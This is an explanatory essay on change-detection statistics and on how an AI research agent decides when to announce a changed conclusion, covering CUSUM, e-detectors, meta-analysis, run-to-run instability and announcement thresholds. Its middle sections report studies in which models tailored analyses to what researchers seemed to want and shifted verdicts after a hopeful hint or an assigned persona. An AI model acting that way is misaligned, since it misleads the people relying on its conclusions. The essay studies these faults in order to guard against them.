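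In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed minimising the worst-case delay. Among all methods that average at least γ looks between false alarms, he sought the one with the shortest expected delay when the moment of change and the data before it are both as unhelpful as possible. For a CUSUM, the least helpful history leaves the sum at zero. Lorden proved that the CUSUM is nearly optimal by this standard when false alarms are rare, and George Moustakides proved in 1986 that it is exactly optimal. Both proofs assume that the agent knows how results are distributed before and after the change. The 8.4-month delay in the table is also measured from a sum of zero. If the chart has been running for a while before the change, the average delay is 7.7 months, according to the R documentation for *xcusum.ad*, so the worst case is not much worse than the usual one.

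Albert Shiryaev took a Bayesian approach in the 1960s. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) explains that he assumed a change that has not yet happened is equally likely to happen at each look, and minimised the average delay in detecting it while capping the probability of a false alarm. The best method is then to track the probability that the change has already happened and raise an alarm when it passes a fixed level. At each look, the agent raises this probability to allow for a change since the last look, then updates it on the new data with Bayes' rule.

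For the ten months in the table, with a 1% chance of change each month, the probability that the fact has changed is 1% in month 3, 23% in month 6 and 80% in month 10. So when the CUSUM passes 4, there is a one in five chance that nothing has changed. If the chance of change is 0.1% a month, the same ten months give a probability of 27%. It would therefore be wrong to treat a CUSUM alarm as strong evidence without considering how often such facts change.

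### E-detectors

The run lengths in the table hold only if results are independent and normally distributed, with a known average and spread before the change. An agent reading published studies rarely knows that much. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) gives a guarantee under weaker assumptions.

Their method starts a new e-process at every look. In betting terms, the agent puts in a fresh €1 each month and bets it against "no change from this month on", while the earlier bets continue. It then adds up the money in all the bets. If this month's data multiply each bet by L, the update is

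new total = L × (old total + 1)

The agent raises an alarm when the total reaches €1/α. Suppose it wants at least 168 months between false alarms on average, so it sets 1/α to 168. If nothing has changed, the bets are at best fair, so the expected total at the alarm can't exceed the expected amount paid in, which is €1 a month. The total at the alarm is at least €168, so the average wait for a false alarm must be at least 168 months.

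With the table's data and bets starting in month 1, the total is €167.69 in month 9 and €362 in month 10. The alarm comes in the same month as before. The agent could also track the largest single bet, which gives a version of the CUSUM, but the total is always at least as large, so it reaches the same threshold no later.

An e-detector is any running measure whose expected value, if nothing has changed, is at most the expected number of looks, no matter when the agent stops. An average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, so an agent that doesn't know how large the shift will be can average e-detectors designed for different sizes.

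Shin and colleagues tested the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers' points difference in each basketball game from 2010 to 2018. They treated an average of −1 or lower as the old state and an average above +1 as an improvement. They assumed only that no points difference would exceed 80, and required at least 1,000 games between false alarms on average. The alarm came during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

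The guarantee can be quite loose. A one-sided CUSUM at threshold 4 corresponds to €55, so the guarantee from the general argument is only 55 months between false alarms. With normally distributed results, the actual figure is about 336 months.

Shin and colleagues also show how to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. To do this, the agent must split a single €1 among all the bets it will ever start, so later bets start with less. If the bet in month t gets 1/(t(t + 1)) of a euro, the one in month 60 starts with about 0.03 cents and needs roughly 16 extra months to make up the difference. The delay grows the longer the agent runs, which is a good reason to accept occasional false alarms when watching for change.

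### Change detection in meta-analysis

Published effects can change over time. *Sequential change detection and monitoring of temporal trends in random‐effects meta‐analysis* (Dogo, Clark and Kulinskaya, 2016) cites a review in which deaths from one type of brain haemorrhage fell between 1960 and 1995, which the review attributed to better diagnosis and treatment.

Dogo and colleagues adapted the CUSUM to studies whose true effects differ. Their test adds up each study's deviation from a target value, giving more weight to more precise studies. To set the alarm threshold, they simulate at least 1,000 histories with the same variation between studies but no change, and find the level that only 5% exceed. In simulations, the false-positive rate stayed close to 5% regardless of the number of studies, their size or how much they varied. Two older sequential methods missed that target, sometimes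 by a wide margin. But the new test detected real changes much less often as the variation between studies increased. A change halfway through the record is especially hard to detect, partly because the test counts some of it as ordinary variation.

They applied the test to 23 trials of intravenous magnesium for heart attacks, published from 1984 to 2004. After seven trials, the pooled odds of death were 61% lower with magnesium. With that estimate as the target, two versions of the test detected a change at trial 15, a third at trial 20, and a fourth at trial 22. Trials 15 and 16 were parts of ISIS-4, a very large study that found no benefit.

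| Trials pooled | Odds of death with magnesium, relative to control |
|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0.39 |
| 1 to 14 | 0.58 |
| 15 to 23 | 0.92 |
| All 23 | 0.77 |

The pooled result for all 23 trials was still statistically significant, so an agent that relied on it would have kept reporting a benefit. In a second example, the new test found no change across 53 trials of nicotine gum.

The effect of magnesium may never have changed. Other care for heart attacks improved over those two decades, which could have reduced the benefit of magnesium, but the early trials may also have found a benefit that was never there. The choice of trial 7 as the target makes this more likely, because several of the methods first found a significant benefit there, and estimates tend to be too high at that point.

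The hospital agent could make the same mistake. Suppose the true rate is always 60%, and the agent announces a benefit after the treated patient leaves first in 15 of the first 20 pairs. If it then uses 75% as its baseline, later results will run about 1.1 standard deviations below that baseline, and a CUSUM at threshold 4 will signal a decline within about eight months. The agent should set its baseline using data collected after the announcement, or allow for the uncertainty in the original estimate.

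The test also can't serve as a live alarm, because it uses the variation among all the studies, including later ones. Dogo and colleagues wrote that well-behaved sequential methods for studies with varying effects did not yet exist. In *Cumulative meta-analysis*, Kulinskaya and Mah later reported the first in-depth simulation study of how well cumulative meta-analysis and CUSUM methods detect trends in such studies.

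### Drift, sparse studies and changing patients

A CUSUM works best for a sudden, lasting shift, but many effects change gradually. Suppose the treatment's effect grows by 0.05 standard deviations a month. With k = 0.5, the sum doesn't tend to rise for the first ten months and, ignoring random variation, passes 4 only after about 23 months. An agent that keeps recalculating its baseline from recent data may never detect the change, because the baseline drifts too. For a steady trend, Dogo and colleagues point to meta-regression, which estimates how the effect varies with time. The announcement should then describe a trend, because the old conclusion didn't stop being true on a single date.

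Most questions also get far fewer than twelve results a year. If two studies appear each year, a CUSUM with a threshold of 4 takes about four years to detect a shift of one standard deviation and gives a false alarm once every 84 years. That threshold is probably too high. According to Bourazas's table, a one-sided CUSUM with a threshold of 2.2 gives one false alarm per 50 studies, or every 25 years, and by Siegmund's approximation it would detect the shift after about five studies. Publication adds delay, since a study that appears this year may describe patients treated several years ago. An agent that orders studies by publication date may therefore date the change to the wrong year.

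Successive results may also be correlated, for example because the same research group ran several studies in a row. With a correlation of 0.5, a CUSUM designed to go 200 observations between false alarms goes only 38 (Bourazas). The usual remedy is to model the correlation and apply the CUSUM to what the model leaves unexplained, but this needs a longer record than most reviews have.

Changes in who takes part are the hardest to interpret. Suppose the treated patient leaves first in 70% of pairs with severe illness and 50% of pairs with mild illness. If the share of severe cases rises from 20% to 80%, the overall rate rises from 54% to 66%, even though the treatment works as well as before for every patient. Dogo and colleagues mention a possible real case, in which the sensitivity of chest X-rays to a lung disease fell by about 1.4% a year. One suggested reason was earlier diagnosis. Early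 disease may be harder to see on an X-ray, so sensitivity could fall without any change in how well X-rays work for a given patient. Changing the agent's model or prompt can also shift the results it records.

The hospital agent can check for a change in the mix of patients by running a separate chart for each level of severity, or by calculating what the overall rate would be if the mix had stayed the same. Separate charts take longer to detect a change because each has less data. If the agent splits its ten monthly pairs evenly between two charts, a jump from 50% to 66% is 0.7 standard deviations on each, and the average delay at threshold 4 rises from about 8 months to about 15.

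## Telling new evidence from the agent's own instability

A CUSUM can't tell a change at the hospital from a change in the agent that reads the hospital's records. Suppose no new pairs arrive for a month and the hospital agent reruns its analysis anyway. It could still return a different verdict, for any of these reasons:

- A language model picks each word at random from the likely candidates, so two runs can settle a borderline case in opposite ways.
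- The search service returns different documents.
- The supplier has replaced the model with a new version.
- Someone has edited the agent's instructions.
- A paper leaves out a detail, and the agent fills the gap differently this time.

Setting a model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero doesn't make its output repeatable in practice, though in theory it should. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports 60,000 runs of coding agents, and success rates varied between identical runs even at temperature zero, sometimes more than at higher temperatures. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 113 of 980 coding tasks (11.5%) switched between pass and fail when the same model tried them again at temperature zero.

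Details missing from a paper can matter just as much. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) had agents reproduce a published survey analysis without its original code. The original paper hadn't reported four choices, such as how it treated a code for missing household income. The agents made defensible choices each time, but these differed from run to run, and the number of respondents in the analysis shifted by up to about 1,000.

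### From search to verdict

Search seems to be the least repeatable step. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) gave Google's Deep Research the same cybersecurity question ten times on one day. They measured the overlap between two reports as the number of items in both divided by the number in either. The median overlap was 0.12 for the organisations, products and other things the reports named, and just over 0.01 for the web pages they cited. A typical report cited 79 pages, so two reports typically shared only one or two. Different pages can support the same claim, so the reports' conclusions may have been more stable than their sources.

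Tools that search only academic papers may be more consistent between runs. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2026), in *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, asked Asta the same ten questions about research metrics twice, four days apart. Between 34% and 96% of the first report's references reappeared in the second, depending on the question.

Some of an agent's instability comes from the search engine rather than the model. *DR Tulu* (2025) found that the same query returned noticeably different results within a short interval, and the results diverged further after a week. In *TaxoBench* (2026), repeated runs varied very little when the agents received a fixed set of papers, but more when they had to find the papers themselves.

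*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) describes two runs in which GPT-5.4 screened the same 1,131 titles and abstracts under nominally identical conditions. The runs disagreed on 94 records (8.3%). One kept 261 of the 316 eligible studies and the other kept 262, but 29 eligible studies appeared in only one of the two sets, so comparing the totals alone would not have revealed the disagreement.

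How the records were presented seemed to matter more than chance. GPT-5.4 kept 83% of the eligible studies when it received the records in separate files and 67% when it received them all at once, although the study didn't vary this factor on its own. Replacing the model also changes decisions. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) measured agreement between pairs of models on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and found scores from 0.81 to 0.94.

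The repeatability of data extraction depends heavily on the task. In *Text mining methods for automated data extraction from health technology assessment reports*, a second run on the same files changed the meaning of only 14 of 840 values (1.7%). In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* (Oami, Okada and colleagues, 2026), three models extracted data from 36 sepsis studies in three separate sessions. Consistency was 76–91% for background details but only 45–66% for outcomes, which are the numbers a meta-analysis pools. Those models date from 2024, and today's are much better but still vary. *Accelerating metadata annotation in collaborative research centers* ran six current models five times each to label biomedical datasets and found an average overlap of 0.78 to 0.91.

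Readers see the agent's verdict, and the best evidence on how often verdicts vary between runs comes from *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (Liu, 2026). Each dataset contained 700 months of simulated stock returns and eight possible predictors, and each agent had to say whether it could forecast returns better than the historical average. Liu ran every agent three times on 40 of the datasets. Two runs on the same data disagreed 12% of the time for Claude Opus 5.5, 15% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 20% for GPT-6.1 Terra.

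### An 8% flip rate over a year

Suppose the hospital agent's usual verdict is "no clear benefit", but each run has an 8% chance of returning "works" on the same data. Two runs will then give different verdicts about 15% of the time (2 × 0.08 × 0.92), which is in line with Liu's results.

If each weekly run has an 8% chance of producing a stray verdict, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.92⁵², or about 99%, and the expected number is about four. The next run will usually return to the old verdict, so an agent that announces every change will send about eight notices a year, none of them prompted by new data. A threshold of €20 gives no protection against this, because its guarantee holds only if the agent reads the data the same way each time.

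One remedy is to run the agent several times each week and publish the majority verdict. With five independent runs, the majority is wrong only when at least three runs err, which happens in 0.45% of weeks. The chance of a spurious flip during the year falls to 21%.

Runs of the same agent are rarely independent, though. They use the same model, which tends to misread the same sentence the same way, and they may all receive the same bad search results that week. The last column of the table assumes that a shared fault makes every run wrong in 2% of weeks, and that independent errors make up the rest of the 8%.

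| Runs per week | Chance of a spurious flip in a year, independent errors | With some shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 3 | 61% | 80% |
| 5 | 21% | 69% |
| 7 | 6% | 66% |

When runs share errors, adding more runs cannot bring the risk below 65%. Voting also helps little when a conclusion is nearly a toss-up. If single runs are wrong 40% of the time, a majority of five is still wrong 32% of the time.

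The screening data from Figalová and colleagues suggest how large the shared part of the errors can be. The next table shows how many eligible studies both members of a pair missed, and how many they would both be expected to miss if their errors were independent.

| Pair of screeners | Missed by both | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, run twice | 40 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 | 21 | 13 |
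| GPT-5.4 and a team of four assistants | 20 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 and the lead reviewer | 9 | 9 |

Running the same model again recovered only 15 more studies, while adding the lead reviewer recovered 46. The true overlaps are probably larger, because the study could confirm eligibility only for records that at least one of four screening procedures had kept. Still, the pattern favours a second opinion from a person or a different model over another run of the same model.

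Letting the runs see each other's work makes their agreement even less informative. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), AI analysts reached different results from the same data, and AI peer review didn't remove the differences. When the analysts converged, they seemed to be imitating the examples they had seen.

### Holding on too firmly and giving way too easily

Random variation is easiest to measure, but models can also revise their beliefs in predictable ways, which a rational agent would not do. In *Martingale Score* (2025), He, Shirado and colleagues tested six models for this, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The models reasoned about future events, contested opinions and whether a conference should accept a paper, while another model rated how strongly they favoured a claim at each step. The score is the slope M in

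change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant

A rational agent's score, M, should be zero. If M is 0.1, a claim that starts at 80% gains on average five percentage points more than one that starts at 30%, regardless of the arguments. Beliefs then tend to move further in the direction they already leaned, which the paper calls entrenchment.

With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, topic and instructions. It averaged 0.04 for forecasts, 0.09 for paper reviews and 0.10 for contested opinions. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions instead, no score differed significantly from zero.

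Higher scores went with less accurate forecasts, which makes it less likely that a positive score simply means the models' first answers were too hesitant and they were right to move further.

These averages are per step, so they can add up. Suppose two runs start at 45% and 55% by chance. With M at 0.1 and an average belief of 50%, they will typically be at about 37% and 63% after ten steps. Entrenchment could turn a trivial starting difference into opposite verdicts, or make an agent look stable while it ignores a real change. He and colleagues tested models that are now old, and only on the models' own reasoning, so it is less clear how far current agents resist new outside evidence.

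The opposite fault is changing a conclusion under pressure without new evidence. If a hospital manager complains that the treatment obviously works but offers no data, the agent should keep its verdict. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) cites earlier work in which models fitted their analyses to what the researcher seemed to want.

Liu tested something close to this by adding one sentence about prior research to the instructions. Opus 5.5 reported success on 32% of datasets when told that forecasting was very unlikely to work, 46% with no added sentence, and 61% when told that earlier research had found a genuine signal. For GPT-6.1 Terra, the figures were 34%, 68% and 87%.

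Some shift in the agents' verdicts would be reasonable if they had grounds to trust the hopeful sentence, and reading it beforehand isn't quite the same as facing a complaint afterwards. But the sentence also produced more positive verdicts on datasets with nothing to find. Giving an agent a persona can have a similar effect. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents assigned different beliefs often reported opposing conclusions from the same data, and each tended to find what its persona believed.

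### Running both pipelines on both sets of evidence

When a verdict changes, both the evidence and the agent's pipeline (its model, instructions, search tools and code) may have changed since the last announcement. The agent can separate their effects by running the old and new pipelines on both the old and new evidence.

Suppose the hospital agent gets a new model in the same month as ten new pairs. In three of the first 100 pairs, the treated patient had moved to a rehabilitation ward the day before the other patient went home. The old model counted that patient as still in hospital, but the new one counts the move as leaving. This raises the number of those 100 pairs in which the treated patient left first from 60 to 63. In the new pairs, the treated patient left first in seven out of ten under either model. The table shows how much money the betting agent would have, with a threshold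 of €20.

| | Old evidence (100 pairs) | New evidence (110 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Old pipeline | €7.49, no clear benefit | €13.74, no clear benefit |
| New pipeline | €25.28, works | €46.38, works |

The new model changed the verdict from "no clear benefit" to "works". The new pipeline reaches €20 without the new pairs, while the old pipeline doesn't reach it even with them. Overall the money grew 6.2-fold, with the new pairs contributing a factor of 1.8 and the rereading a factor of 3.4. An agent that compared only this month's result with last month's could wrongly attribute the changed verdict to the new data, which arrived at the same time.

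There are four possible patterns:

| Old pipeline on new evidence | New pipeline on old evidence | What changed the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| New verdict | Old verdict | The evidence |
| Old verdict | New verdict | The pipeline |
| New verdict | New verdict | Either would have been enough |
| Old verdict | Old verdict | Only the two together |

One run per combination isn't enough. With an 8% flip rate, there is a 28% chance that at least one of the four runs gives a flipped conclusion. Taking the majority of five runs for each combination cuts this to about 2% if the runs are independent, but requires 20 runs. If the model and the instructions have both changed, separating their effects too takes eight combinations instead of four.

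The test works only if the old pipeline still exists, so the agent needs to record the exact model version, instructions and search queries, and keep a copy of every document it used. Repeating the old search with a date limit can't replace those copies, because it might return older papers that the first search missed.

Suppliers can make it impossible to freeze a model. Liu could get Sol and Terra only under undated names, so the supplier might replace either with a newer model under the same name. Liu therefore reran the original instructions when later testing a new one on both models. In the rerun, on data with no signal, Sol reported success 20% of the time, up from 16%, and Terra 41%, down from 44%, so there was little sign of a large change.

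The agent can run the new pipeline on only the saved documents, even after a supplier has retired the old model. If this produces the new verdict, the change didn't require new evidence.

The agent should also store what it took from each source so that it can list which studies entered or left the analysis and which values changed. In the hospital example, the list would have three entries, which a person could check in minutes.

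Reruns with no new evidence show how often the pipeline raises false alarms. The agent should repeat every step from the search onwards, because rerunning only the final judgement would leave out most of the variation. Rerunning one conclusion gives only a rough estimate of how often it flips. If it flips in four of 50 reruns, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 19%. An agent with 1,000 conclusions can measure its average rate much more precisely by rerunning each one once, but that average may hide a few conclusions that flip constantly.

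### When the new reading is better

One objection is that this treats a change of method as noise. The objection is right that an agent should change its conclusion when a better model reads old evidence correctly. Human reviews contain many mistakes that a better reader could fix. *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other* cites a check of 201 systematic reviews in which 85% had at least one extraction error. Better tools may also find studies that earlier searches missed. In *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, the search tool Elicit found 24–67% of the known studies in four reviews, compared with 18% in a 2023 test on a different review. An agent that waited for new trials before correcting such errors would keep publishing an answer already found to be wrong.

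But a newer reading isn't always better, and even a strong model can misjudge good data. *NIBench* (2026) asked models to judge claims about brain imaging with and without access to the data. The data raised Claude Opus 5.5's overall accuracy from 59% to 73%, but on one of the three research questions, its usual answer changed from wrong to right for one claim and from right to wrong for three others.

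A person should check the readings that changed, without knowing which model produced each one. Checking a sample of the unchanged readings is also worthwhile, because an error that both models make won't show up as a change.

Whoever runs the agent should also choose the new pipeline before seeing how it affects published conclusions. Otherwise each new pipeline is another chance to cross the threshold, much like an extra look at the data. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) describes a Cochrane project that tests new AI tools side by side against a shared control group, and adds or drops tools as results come in. A new pipeline could go through a similar trial on questions with known answers.

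If the new reading holds up, the agent should announce the change and say that the method caused it. For the hospital, the notice could read: "We now conclude that the treatment works. A new model read three of the first 100 records differently, and we have checked them. This month's ten new pairs would not have changed the conclusion on their own."

A notice that attributed the change to new evidence would mislead readers. They would think the change came from data on more patients, and might count the announcement as independent support for another study. They would also think the old conclusion had been a fair reading of the data at the time, when the agent had misread the data. And they would have no reason to question the agent's other conclusions. If the old model miscounted transfers to rehabilitation wards here, it probably did so wherever such transfers occurred, so every conclusion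 that depends on them needs to be rechecked.

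## How much a conclusion must change to be worth announcing

An agent can be right that something has changed but have no good reason to interrupt its readers. Suppose the hospital agent has followed 10,000 pairs, and the treated patient left first in 5,150 of them. If the treatment did nothing, a split at least this uneven would occur only about three times in a thousand, so the agent can be almost sure that the treatment helps. But the treated patient left first in only 103 pairs for every 97 in which the untreated patient did, and few hospitals would pay for so small a benefit.

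A change can also be important but far from certain. Suppose that among the first 100 pairs, two treated patients die and no untreated patients do. Finding that the treatment kills people would matter far more than finding that it shortens their stay. But if the treatment had no effect on deaths, two deaths would both fall in the treated group one time in four.

The materiality threshold is the smallest change in a conclusion that would matter to someone acting on it. The term comes from accounting, where an error is material if it could influence the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. If hospitals would use the treatment only when the treated patient leaves first in at least 55% of pairs, the agent should check whether the true rate is at least 55%, rather than just above 50%.

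That question takes much more data to answer. If the true rate is 60%, an agent betting against "50%" reaches €20 after about 149 pairs on average. An agent betting against "55% or less" needs about 588, which takes almost five years instead of 15 months. An approach that needs less data is to keep the €20 threshold for a benefit of any size and announce the benefit only if the estimate is also above 55%. But the estimate tends to be too high when the evidence first crosses a threshold, so the agent should say in the notice that the size of the benefit is still uncertain.

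### Weighing a false alarm against silence

How sure the agent needs to be before announcing a change depends on F, the harm from a false alarm, and M, the harm from staying silent about a real change.

| | The conclusion has changed | It has not changed |
|---|---|---|
| Announce | 0 | F |
| Stay silent | M | 0 |

If p is the probability that the conclusion has changed by a material amount, announcing has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and silence has an expected cost of pM. Announcing is cheaper when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

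p / (1 − p) > F / M

The left side is the odds that the conclusion has changed. Suppose wrongly announcing that a treatment works would do four times as much harm as failing to announce a real benefit, because hospitals would buy the treatment, retrain their staff and then have to undo it all. The agent should then announce when the odds exceed 4 to 1, a probability above 80%. If the time spent reading a correct notice does a tenth as much harm as failing to announce a real change, the threshold rises to 82%.

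Whether an agent announces a change can depend on its prior, because the rule uses the probability that the true rate exceeds 55%. After 60 successes in 100 pairs, an agent that began by treating every rate as equally likely would put that probability at 84% and announce. An agent that began with half its belief on "no effect" (a rate of 50%) and spread the rest evenly from 50% to 100% would put it at 55% and stay silent.

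By Bayes' rule, the odds of a change are the starting odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so the agent needs a likelihood ratio of F/M times the starting odds against a change. If F/M is 4 and the starting odds are even, a ratio of 4 is enough. If only 2% of conclusions have changed, the starting odds against a change are 49 to 1 and the agent needs a ratio of 196. At a true rate of 60%, the agent needs about 69 pairs to reach a ratio of 4 and about 262 to reach 196.

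If a false alarm is four times as bad as a missed change, an e-value threshold of 20 is right only when about one conclusion in six has changed. But that threshold limits false alarms to 5% even if the agent's starting odds are badly wrong. A threshold of 4 gives much weaker protection, since up to a quarter of useless treatments could reach it at some point. An agent that doesn't trust its prior could require both a high enough probability that the conclusion has changed and an e-value of at least 20.

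### Safety warnings

With safety warnings, however, silence about a real danger usually does more harm than a false warning. If it would do ten times as much harm, the agent should warn once the probability that the danger is real exceeds about 9% (odds of 1 to 10).

Suppose the agent initially thought there was a 5% chance that the treatment triples the risk of death and a 95% chance that it has no effect on deaths. If it triples the risk, each of the two deaths has a three in four chance of being in the treated group, so both would be there 56% of the time, compared with 25% if it has no effect. Seeing both deaths in the treated group therefore raises the probability of harm from 5% to about 11%, which is enough for a warning, although the same probability of a benefit would be too low to announce one.

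An agent that warns at a probability of 11% will be wrong about eight times in nine, even if its probabilities are accurate. Its warning should therefore say "two deaths in the treated group, which may be chance" rather than "the treatment increases deaths". A false warning also does harm if hospitals stop using something that helps, and frequent false warnings may make readers less willing to act on the next one.

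### Waiting for the next trial

The agent can also wait. Suppose a trial is about to report, and its result has a 10% chance of being wrong whether or not the conclusion has changed. Readers will rely on the conclusion for another 20 months, so each month of delay adds a loss of M/20. Suppose also that M is 1, F is 4, and the agent is 85% sure the conclusion has changed, which is above the 80% bar.

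Announcing immediately has an expected cost of 0.15 × 4 = 0.60. If the agent waits a month for the trial, it can lose in three ways:

- The trial wrongly confirms a change that isn't real (a 1.5% chance), which adds 0.06 to the expected cost.
- The trial wrongly contradicts a real change (8.5%) and the agent stays silent, which adds 0.085.
- The trial rightly confirms the change (76.5%), but the announcement comes a month late, which adds 0.04.

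The total is about 0.18, so waiting is much better. The table shows how sure the agent should be before it announces without waiting. The benefit column uses losses of 4 to 1, and the harm column uses losses of 1 to 10.

| Trial reports in | Announce a benefit now if belief exceeds | Warn of harm now if belief exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| No trial expected | 80% | 9% |
| 12 months | 85% | 12% |
| 6 months | 91% | 20% |
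| 1 month | 96% | 38% |

Waiting has no value if no possible result would change the decision. If the agent's belief is above 97%, even a contrary result from this trial would leave that belief above 80%.

Another trial is almost always on the way, so an agent that decides afresh each month whether to announce a change could wait indefinitely. Reviewers who use the Framework for Adaptive Meta-analysis can avoid this problem because they fix the date of their analysis before they know any results. Seidler and colleagues explain that the reviewers look for the earliest date when the available trials will have enough participants to detect the effect and a large share of all the information that the eligible trials will ever provide. Reviewers can then avoid waiting months or years for small amounts of data that would add little certainty.

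Announcing early also carries a risk. Seidler and colleagues warn that the pooled result may overstate the benefit if some planned trials haven't reported, even when the number of participants looks sufficient. They recommend naming the trials in advance and, where possible, waiting for all of them. An agent could do the same by recording which trials it is waiting for and the latest date on which it will decide.

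### Two cut-offs instead of one

Once the agent has published the verdict that a treatment "works", that verdict stands until the agent withdraws it. If a false withdrawal is four times as bad as leaving a wrong "works" in place, the agent should withdraw only when it is at least 80% sure that the treatment doesn't help, which means the probability it gives to a benefit has fallen to 20% or less. While that probability is between 20% and 80%, the agent should keep whichever verdict it has already published.

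Requiring stronger evidence to reverse a published conclusion than to keep it is called hysteresis. Similarly, a thermostat might turn the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, so that the boiler doesn't keep switching on and off around 20. The agent's lower cut-off doesn't have to be 20%, and it is 50% if wrongly keeping a published "works" is as bad as wrongly reversing it.

Three agents hold the same beliefs over ten months. All announce "works" when belief reaches 80%, but they withdraw it at different points.

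| Month | Belief | Withdraws below 80% | Withdraws below 50% | Withdraws below 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | no clear benefit | no clear benefit | no clear benefit |
| 2 | 83% | works | works | works |
| 3 | 76% | no clear benefit | works | works |
| 4 | 81% | works | works | works |
| 5 | 74% | no clear benefit | works | works |
| 6 | 82% | works | works | works |
| 7 | 65% | no clear benefit | works | works |
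| 8 | 41% | no clear benefit | no clear benefit | works |
| 9 | 28% | no clear benefit | no clear benefit | works |
| 10 | 17% | no clear benefit | no clear benefit | no clear benefit |

The agent with a single cut-off makes six announcements, and the others make two each. But if the treatment doesn't work, the final withdrawal comes one month later from the agent whose lower cut-off is 50%, and three months later from the one whose lower cut-off is 20%.

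The reversals in the single cut-off column are typical. The average of a rational agent's possible future beliefs must equal its current belief, so a belief at 80% has at most a 25% chance of ever falling to 20%. If the chance were higher, the average would be below 80% even if the belief reached 100% in every other case. The same argument gives the maximum chance of falling to any other level. The figures below hold if beliefs move in small steps until the truth is known.

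| Lower cut-off | Chance of withdrawing after announcing at 80% | Share of withdrawals that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 79% | 95% | 79% |
| 50% | 40% | 50% |
| 20% | 25% | 20% |

When the two cut-offs are almost equal, the agent ends up withdrawing nearly every announcement, and in most of those cases the treatment does work. With a lower cut-off of 20%, the agent still eventually withdraws every false "works", but it takes longer.

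Hysteresis should apply to the verdict and the announcements, not to the agent's belief. In month 9, the strictest agent's page still shows "works" while its belief is 28%. If the page also gives that figure, a hospital about to sign a contract can see that the agent now thinks the verdict is probably wrong. Hysteresis also keeps small variations between runs from changing the verdict, but a bad run that moves the belief from 85% to 10% will still change it.

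### What credit ratings show about the delay

Credit-rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's, which grade borrowers by how likely they are to default, have used a policy like this for decades. They say they change a rating only when they are unlikely to reverse it soon afterwards. Many funds are allowed to hold only bonds above a certain grade, so a downgrade can force them to sell. If the agency reversed the downgrade a few weeks later, those funds would have sold unnecessarily.

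Gunter Löffler modelled this policy in *Avoiding the rating bounce* (2005) and showed that it could explain three puzzling features of ratings. They seldom change, they lag behind changes in the borrower's actual risk, and a downgrade is more likely to be followed by another downgrade than by an upgrade. Two cut-offs produce the last pattern because, by the time an agency lowers a rating, the borrower is already closer to the next boundary down than to the one it has just crossed.

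Löffler also found that avoiding reversals can lose more information than checking a borrower's credit only twice a year. For a research agent, that would be like reading every month but leaving readers worse informed than if it had read every six months.

Critics of the agencies often make the same complaint about delay. The best-known case is the energy company Enron, which the main agencies rated investment grade until four days before it filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. Hysteresis may not be the only reason for such delays, since the borrower usually pays for its rating and the agency may be reluctant to offend it. Still, Edward Altman and Herbert Rijken found in *How Rating Agencies Achieve Rating Stability* (2004) that agencies wait until the gap between a borrower's rating and its apparent credit quality passes a threshold, and then close only part of the gap.

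Investors can get faster information from bond prices, but a hospital has no equivalent for a treatment, so a long delay by the hospital agent does more harm. This seems a good reason to prefer a lower cut-off nearer 50% when the published verdict could hurt someone. Rating agencies also use watch lists to warn investors that a borrower's rating may change before they have decided. The agent could do the same while its belief is between the two cut-offs.

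### What reviewers count as an important change

Medical reviewers have tried to define a material change in more practical terms. *How Quickly Do Systematic Reviews Go Out of Date?* (Shojania and colleagues, 2007) checked 100 reviews for signals in later evidence that an update was needed, and found that the median time before one was needed was 5.5 years. A quantitative signal was a change in statistical significance, or a change of at least 50% in effect size, for a main outcome or for deaths. Qualitative signals included new information about harm, a substantially different description of how well the treatment worked, and new caveats that would affect clinical decisions.

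By these criteria, 57 of the 100 reviews eventually showed a signal. Cumpston and Flemyng report that 15% showed one within a year of publication. Only 4% showed one within a year of the end of the literature search. Much of the early ageing therefore happened while authors were writing and journals were reviewing. An agent that publishes within days of its search would avoid most of it.

The quantitative signals are easy to automate, but they are a poor threshold for materiality. The clerk's correction in the hospital example would count as a signal because it made the result statistically significant, even though the estimate barely changed. The 50% rule can also treat similar changes differently when effects are small. In the *AutoAnalysis* figures, the gain from adding AI to a human fell by 17%, from 0.64 to 0.53, while the shortfall against the better of the two alone grew by 52%, from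 0.23 to 0.35. The two estimates changed by almost the same amount, but only the shortfall would trigger an update. These signals work better as a quick way to decide which conclusions need a full analysis.

Garner, Hopewell and colleagues (2016), in *When and how to update systematic reviews*, start from the question instead of the numbers. As Cumpston and Flemyng describe it, their checklist has three steps:

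- Check that the question still matters to people making decisions, that they use the review, and that its authors did it well.
- Look for new studies, new information or better methods.
- Judge whether adding them would change the findings or the review's credibility.

It can be worth updating a review just to make it more credible. An old review that adds recent trials and reaches the same answer is easier to trust, but nobody needs to act differently, so an agent should make that kind of update without announcing it.

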